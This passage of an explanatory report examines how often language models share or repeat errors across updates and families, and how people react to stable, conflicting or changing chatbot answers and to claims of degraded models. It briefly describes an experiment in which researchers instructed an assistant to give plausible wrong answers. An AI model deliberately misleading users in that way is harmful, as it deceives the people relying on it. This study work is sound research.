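Many updates start from the old version's weights. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, for example, trained the existing model further, so a mistake that the new training didn't touch could easily carry over. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case of shared mistakes between two related models, Llama 3.1 70B and a version of Llama 3.2 that can also read images. When both were wrong on a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time.

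A new model can also learn from an older one's outputs, including the mistakes. *ReverseMath* (2026) reversed math problems that models could solve, so that the original answer became part of the question. When one model failed a reversed problem, other models from its family were more likely to fail it than models from other families. The paper suggests shared training data, similar post-training, memorized answers and learning from larger models as possible causes, but does not separate their effects.

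Even a model trained from scratch will probably be trained on many of the same documents. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions about texts that their publishers had later corrected. More than half of the replies matched neither the original nor the correction. Of the 127 that matched one of them, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous original. On three questions, all five models repeated the original error. One of these questions was about an EU regulation on plastics that touch food. The models answered that a certain test was optional, as in the original text, although the correction makes it mandatory.

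Some questions also make a particular mistake more likely. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) studies questions in which a familiar association suggests a wrong answer that a less obvious fact rules out. Such an association can lead unrelated models to the same error, though rarely all of them. At least one of eight model setups failed on 1,489 of the 2,925 questions, but all eight failed on only 10.

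Some errors that models appear to share are faults in the answer key. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimous and marked wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA questions. On one of these, all four gave an energy of 1900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in another unit. Such faults make models' mistakes look more alike than they are, and no model update will correct the key.

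### Four measures of shared error

Published figures on shared errors range from under 10% to almost 100%, partly because researchers measure different things. The 100-question example gives a different result on each of four common measures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both versions fail | 8 / 11 | 73% |
| Correlation between the two versions' errors | (0.11 − 0.03) / 0.143 | 0.56 |
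| Shared failures, out of all questions either version failed | 11 / 24 | 46% |
| Old wrong answers that the new version repeats | 8 / 20 | 40% |

In the correlation, 0.11 is the share of questions on which both versions are wrong, 0.03 is the share expected by chance, and 0.143 is the product of the standard deviations of the two versions' errors. The tenant needs the last measure because it shows how often a wrong answer survives an update.

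Kim and colleagues used the published answers of hundreds of models to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with four options per question, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. After allowing for other factors, pairs from the same company agreed on errors 2 to 7 percentage points more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed on errors more often.

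Smaller tests had similar results. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models on GPQA. When both models in a pair missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected by chance. Each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions.

The highest figure comes from a test on law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and report that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that average includes questions that only one model missed, it overstates the agreement. But a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, so the models' errors did not cancel out.

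### Better models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether errors become more alike as models improve. Their score, built like Cohen's kappa, uses the probabilities two models give to each option to calculate the chance that they choose the same one. It then compares that chance with the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy.

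Among 130 models, the score rose with accuracy. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so a common starting model or copying within a company can't easily explain the trend. Question difficulty also explained little of it. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes to it.

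Recent models show how much this weakens agreement as evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, the same as in the 100-question example. The test has only two options, like the tenant's yes-or-no question, so two models that are both wrong always agree. If two models were each right 92% of the time and their errors were independent, they would be right in 99% of the cases where they agreed, compared with 95% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

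*FinGREAT* (2026) had models classify passages from financial reports. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each failed on 35 of 483 passages, and 27 of those passages were the same for both models. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared two or three.

### Why one study found so little overlap

Tan and colleagues report a much lower figure. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B repeated in every sample. They conclude that such errors tend to be specific to one model.

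Several features of the test lower the figure. The test counts all of Qwen's repeated errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama model got right. The models answered in their own words, which allows many more wrong answers than a list of four options, and a match counted only if Llama repeated the error consistently. If Llama failed on half of the questions Qwen repeatedly got wrong, gave Qwen's wrong answer in 40% of those cases and did so consistently half the time, the result would be 10% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). Tan's figure is therefore compatible with Kim's, but it comes from two families and is weak evidence about successive versions of one model.

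How often models share an error also depends on the kind of error. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in which models referred to things that don't exist. Of the invented modules, 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other inventions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a strong correlation, 0.77 on average, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Forecasts probably exaggerate the similarity, since an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

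### Successive versions of one family

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, provides some of the most direct data on updates. Models answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table covers questions that the older version got wrong with a confidence of at least 70:

| Update | Confident errors | Corrected by the newer version |
|---|---|---|
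| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 80 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 66 | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 to V3.2 | 160 | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 83% |

Claude Opus 4.5 still failed on 65% of its predecessor's confident errors, while Gemma 4 failed on only 17%. The data don't show how often the newer version gave the same wrong answer when it failed again. If that rate was between Kim's average of 60% and the 97% for the two related Llama models, roughly 39% to 63% of the confident wrong answers survived the Opus update, and 10% to 17% survived the Gemma update.

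Suppose an old answer is 80% likely to be right and right answers survive 95% of the time. Surviving an update like the one to Opus 4.5 would raise that probability to between 86% and 91%. Surviving one like Gemma's would raise it to 96% or 97%. Survival is therefore stronger evidence that an answer is right when the update corrected many old mistakes. A minor update leaves most answers unchanged whether they are right or wrong, so surviving one is little evidence that an answer is right.

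Version numbers are a poor guide to how much has changed. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a language or a dance. The most common answer differed between DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 in 40 of the categories. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had models find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra chose the same step far more often than either chose the same step as GPT-5.5, partly because GPT-5.5's own answers often varied when it was given the same task again.

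The tenant could ask another company's chatbot instead of waiting for an update, but its errors may be no more independent than an updated version's. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that using the same model twice made joint failures more common, but two models from the same company did not consistently fail together more often than two from different companies. Other tests do find that errors are more correlated within a model family. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), which covers 17 models that answer questions about images, the correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them.

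The tenant may also already be able to partly predict whether an answer will survive. In five updates of small open models, Sheng and Lu found that the right answers lost on a multiple-choice test were mostly ones in which the old version had little confidence. When a lost answer was compared with a kept one, the lost answer had the lower confidence 74% to 84% of the time, against 50% by chance. On difficult mathematics and programming, the figure was only 44% to 70%. If the old version answered no in all five runs, the tenant already had reason to expect that answer to survive, so its survival is less informative than that of an answer that had varied between runs.

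### When nothing was updated

An answer can also stay the same because the model hasn't changed. If a housing charity's website uses a pinned snapshot and the tenant asks it the same question every month for a year, all twelve answers come from the same model, so they are no better as evidence than twelve answers collected in one afternoon.

*Not One Belief* (2026) followed 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had already given twice to trivia questions. Asking the original question in a new conversation corrected none of them, and continuing to ask in the same conversation corrected only three by the tenth turn. Messages that contained the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording.

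### Stable answers that go out of date

An answer that stays the same can become less likely to be right over time. Suppose an answer about deposits was 90% likely to be right when the model's training data ended, and rules of this kind have a 5% chance of changing each year. Three years later, the same answer is 77% likely to be right (0.9 × 0.95³), ignoring the rare change that makes a wrong answer right. The three years start when the training data ends, which may be long before the tenant first asks.

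A new model version may still not reflect a rule change. Only one of the 15 models in the Colombian test correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling on job security. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to training data that ended before the ruling. That may not be true of every model, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out more than a year after the ruling. Older documents in the training data may outnumber those that mention a recent change. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) describes models that keep giving superseded guidance and others that mix old and new advice in one answer. A mixed answer can look up to date because part of it has changed.

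If the law changed between the two versions, an unchanged answer is a bad sign, and current documents help more than another run. In July 2026, *AusClinBench* (2026) tested ten models on Australian clinical policy. When one model answered everything twice, 276 of its 284 answers stayed the same, so repetition could have exposed at most eight errors. Live web search improved every model, to between 84% and 95% accuracy. It also improved the models on questions where the easiest answer to find online was an outdated or foreign rule, although the researchers had expected it to make them worse.

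## How people react to stable and changing answers

People who use an AI system regularly learn which of its answers to trust, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. Suppose the tenant has noticed that the chatbot explains leases well but miscalculates deadlines. A new version that calculates deadlines correctly but makes mistakes about leases could lead the tenant into more errors than the old one, even if it is more accurate overall.

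### Updates that break learned expectations

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, so the doctor may make wrong decisions about some of them.

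The researchers tested this effect with a game for paid online workers. An AI called Marvin labeled 150 objects as defective or not. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16). To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

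After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For another group, it also introduced new errors. Workers in the first group did better after the update, while those in the second did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. The paper shows these results in a graph but does not state effect sizes.

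The payments show how this can happen. A worker who knows all of Marvin's weaknesses accepts 80% of the labels and earns 3.2 cents per object on average. Suppose an update corrects half of the old errors but makes Marvin mislabel another 5% of all objects, which it used to get right. If the worker keeps accepting labels on the same objects as before, average earnings fall to 2.2 cents per object (0.75 × 4 − 0.05 × 16). The corrections don't raise earnings because the worker still doesn't accept Marvin's labels on those objects.

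Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what people have learned with a compatibility score:

C = questions both versions get right / questions the old version got right

In the earlier 100-question example, the score is 95% overall but only 81% (13 out of 16) on housing law. The researchers also define a local version of compatibility, which covers only the cases where a particular user trusts the AI. For example, a tenant who never asks about chemistry is unaffected if the chemistry answers get worse.

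The researchers also calculated the score for simple programs that predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. They trained each program on 200 examples and then trained a replacement on 5,000. Every replacement was better, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. The increase in training examples was unusually large, so these scores are weak evidence about updates to current chatbots.

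Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts this method to each user. In one test that treated groups in a data set as users, the adapted method improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 60% for one group but only about 4% for two others.

### Two or three answers at once

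A product could warn people that answers vary by showing them several. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, tested this with 252 people in the United States and Britain. They asked each person which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which was right, or Germany. The table covers people whose own first answer differed from the one that all or most of the passages gave:

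| Passages | People | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15 | 14 (93%) |
| Two that agreed | 21 | 21 (100%) |
| Three that agreed | 21 | 19 (90%) |
| Three, split two to one | 54 | 38 (70%) |

People were less likely to switch when one passage disagreed with the other two, but most still followed the majority. One participant explained, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

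Of the 19 people who had correctly chosen the United Kingdom and then read only passages that named Germany, 18 switched. When two passages named Germany and one named the United Kingdom, 11 of 16 switched. Showing several answers therefore did not protect people when all of the answers were wrong, and repeated runs also fail to expose the error in that case.

Conflicting passages lowered people's ratings of the AI's abilities by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23). They raised scores on three comprehension questions by 0.13 (0.07 to 0.20), perhaps because people read more carefully. One participant wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". Both effects are small. Average comprehension scores were similar with and without conflicts, and the gain appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many passages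 were correct. One of the three questions asked which country had the most laureates, so the score partly measures whether people chose the right passage.

The gain in comprehension was clear with two passages but not with three. Lee and colleagues suggest that people given three passages skimmed them and followed the majority. These results come from one question, with passages the researchers had edited by hand, and participants could not ask the AI follow-up questions.

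Some participants wrongly thought the passages differed because the AI had become confused by conflicting information or had looked up the wrong facts. A person who believes this might wrongly expect a second attempt to fix the problem.

### Contradictions and repetition in conversation

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three factual questions. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants accepted it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they accepted it in 9 of those. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence was 6.2 in the wrong answers they accepted and 6.0 in the right ones.

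The participants then returned to the same questions and tried follow-up prompts, such as telling ChatGPT it was wrong and should try again. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The reasons they gave included ChatGPT repeating the same answer several times, which made them more confident, and changing its answer, which made them less confident. The study had only 16 participants, so these figures don't show how common such reactions are.

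The tenant would probably feel more confident after five matching answers too, even though the model may be repeating a mistake.

A contradiction often made participants look further. When one asked whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded, ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant spent three more rounds checking individual facts and reached the right answer. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), an analysis of students' ChatGPT conversations, also reports that students often noticed wrong or contradictory replies and either got frustrated or tried to get a better answer. Such conversations can't show how often people fail to notice such replies.

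Kim and colleagues followed up with an experiment on 308 people. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and the researchers varied whether it explained its answer and whether it linked to sources. Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta, whether it was right or wrong. People followed wrong answers less often when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

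For example, one question asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A "yes" followed by figures of 213 million for Brazil and 440 million for the continent contradicts itself, since 213 million is less than half of 440 million. The researchers took Theta's explanations from ChatGPT rather than assigning contradictions at random, and only some of the wrong explanations contained contradictions. Those explanations may also have been less convincing in other ways, so the result on contradictions is weaker evidence than those on explanations and sources.

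Much less evidence exists on how people react when a chatbot's model changes. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which people use an AI assistant to look for information in videos. In one condition, the researchers instruct the assistant to give plausible wrong answers in the third round. That is a far larger change than an ordinary update, which leaves most answers the same. To study updates, researchers could switch between two real versions of a model partway through an experiment and record how long people take to notice.

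### The belief that a model has been made worse

Complaints that a model has declined often follow a launch. Users of GPT-4 began complaining in May 2023, and by July some were calling it "lazier" and "dumber". TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* quotes Peter Welinder, then a vice president at OpenAI, who denied that the company had made GPT-4 dumber and hypothesized that "when you use it more heavily, you start noticing issues you didn't see before."

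The arithmetic supports his explanation. If 2% of a model's answers contain an obvious mistake, a person who asks it 10 questions a week has an 18% chance of seeing at least one that week (1 − 0.98¹⁰), while a person who asks the same model 100 questions has an 87% chance. But heavier use was not the whole explanation in 2023, because GPT-4's behavior also changed between March and June.

Early success can also make an unchanged model seem to decline. Suppose a model completes 70% of difficult tasks, and 1,000 people each give it five at launch. About 168 of them will see it complete all five, and they are probably the most likely to praise it. When they each give it five more, about 140 of the 168 will see at least one failure.

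Reactions to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 followed this pattern of praise and then disappointment. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports that users were enthusiastic at first but within days complained that the model had been dumbed down. According to the article, Chinese-speaking users had the worst problems, and many got answers from a weaker model. It suggests that OpenAI may have lacked computing power or limited the model on purpose, but offers no evidence for either.

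On September 15, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT and Codex. 快科技 presents the release as the start of a repair and reports that some users noticed a partial improvement. The article includes no statement from OpenAI and no before-and-after measurements. Users who expected a repair might also have judged the next few answers more favorably.

Heavier use could explain many of the complaints in both years, but not why Chinese-speaking users in particular would receive a weaker model. If they did, routing was the more likely cause. The article draws on forum posts, though, which can't show whether these users got worse answers or just complained more.

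The article recommends a web page that tries to identify the model behind the Astra name from its answers to three random challenges. The page relies on patterns in the random numbers each model makes up, as Bruckner's test does. In principle, this could reveal that a weaker model was answering, but it couldn't show whether Astra itself had become worse. The article doesn't say how often the page identifies models correctly.

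Benchmark comparisons can also wrongly suggest that a model has declined. During the complaints about Claude in 2026, one claim of a decline was based on two benchmark runs. According to TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount*, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the runs had used different sets of tasks, and that results on comparable tasks had changed only modestly. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, called claims of secret degradation false, though he confirmed that the default reasoning effort was now medium. Anthropic's investigation that April traced some of the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, so the complaints were partly justified even though the benchmark comparison was bad evidence for them.

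The complaints about Codex in 2025 were similarly mixed. Neither OpenAI's main product metrics nor its employees' use of Codex had shown an obvious decline, yet the investigation found several small faults. Some users had also reported that tasks were taking much longer. Tibo writes that response times had improved overall, but that in some of the reported sessions the model kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits. Those users may well have been right about their own sessions.

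### What ten tasks can and cannot show

Suppose a user tries ten tasks in one week and ten similar tasks the next, and notices a decline if the model completes at least two fewer. The table compares a model that stays at 80% with one that falls to 70%:

| Success rate | User notices a decline | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Falls from 80% to 70% | 40% | 60% |

One user in five would think an unchanged model had declined, and three in five would miss a real decline. If there is a 10% chance in any week that the model has fallen to 70%, a user who thinks it has declined has only about an 18% chance of being right. To detect this fall 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%, the user would need about 290 tasks in each week.

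A rare fault is even easier to miss. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. If the servers had routed each request independently, about 92% of users who sent ten requests would never have encountered it (0.992¹⁰).

Online complaints combine many of these small samples, but mostly those that showed a decline. If 1,000 people each run the ten-task comparison on an unchanged model, about 200 will see a decline and another 200 will see an equally large improvement, but those who see an improvement have less reason to post. A large number of complaints may therefore mean only that many people use the product. A sudden rise in the share of users who complain is a better sign of a fault, though a widely shared post could also cause such a rise.

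### Showing runs, versions and changes

Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model is over 90% accurate on the subject and two when it is less accurate. In simulations based on their data, showing two answers improved comprehension at every accuracy level from 50% to 98%, whereas showing three reduced it. People rated the AI lower when they saw two or three answers. With three, the ratings stayed low even when the model was very accurate, so people might ignore a good model.

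A second answer also takes time to read. The passages in the experiment had up to 180 words, so each extra passage would take up to 45 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how often the answers conflict when the first is wrong. With a model like Mercury Decide, which repeated nearly all its wrong answers on the medical test, a second answer would rarely help.

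Lee and colleagues also suggest that products could show what percentage of a model's outputs share an answer. This figure is quick to read, but people could easily mistake it for the chance that the answer is right. The label "10 out of 10 answers agree" would look the same on an easy test as on MedXpertQA, where unanimous answers were mostly wrong. It would be safer to show how often unanimous answers to similar questions were correct.

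These experiments don't test version labels or change notices directly. A label would at least let the tenant see that the two answers about the deposit came from different models. But Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that people also need to know where the new version makes different mistakes. A notice that the system had become less reliable for elderly patients would tell the doctor much more than one that it was now 98% accurate. Providers could write such notices from their regression tests, for the subjects those tests cover. A vague notice might do some harm, because people who know a model has changed may blame the update for ordinary variation.

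Checking sources has better experimental support. In the study of 16 people, participants reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. In 4 of the 30 cases where they checked sources, they still accepted a wrong answer.

Showing people arguments for and against a claim, which is similar to showing them two conflicting answers, may not help them judge it any better than a search engine would. Si, Goyal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), had 80 people check factual claims. People who read a model's explanation worked faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Explanations that argued both sides reduced this over-reliance but did not make people significantly more accurate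 than search did. Showing search results and explanations together was no better than showing search results alone.
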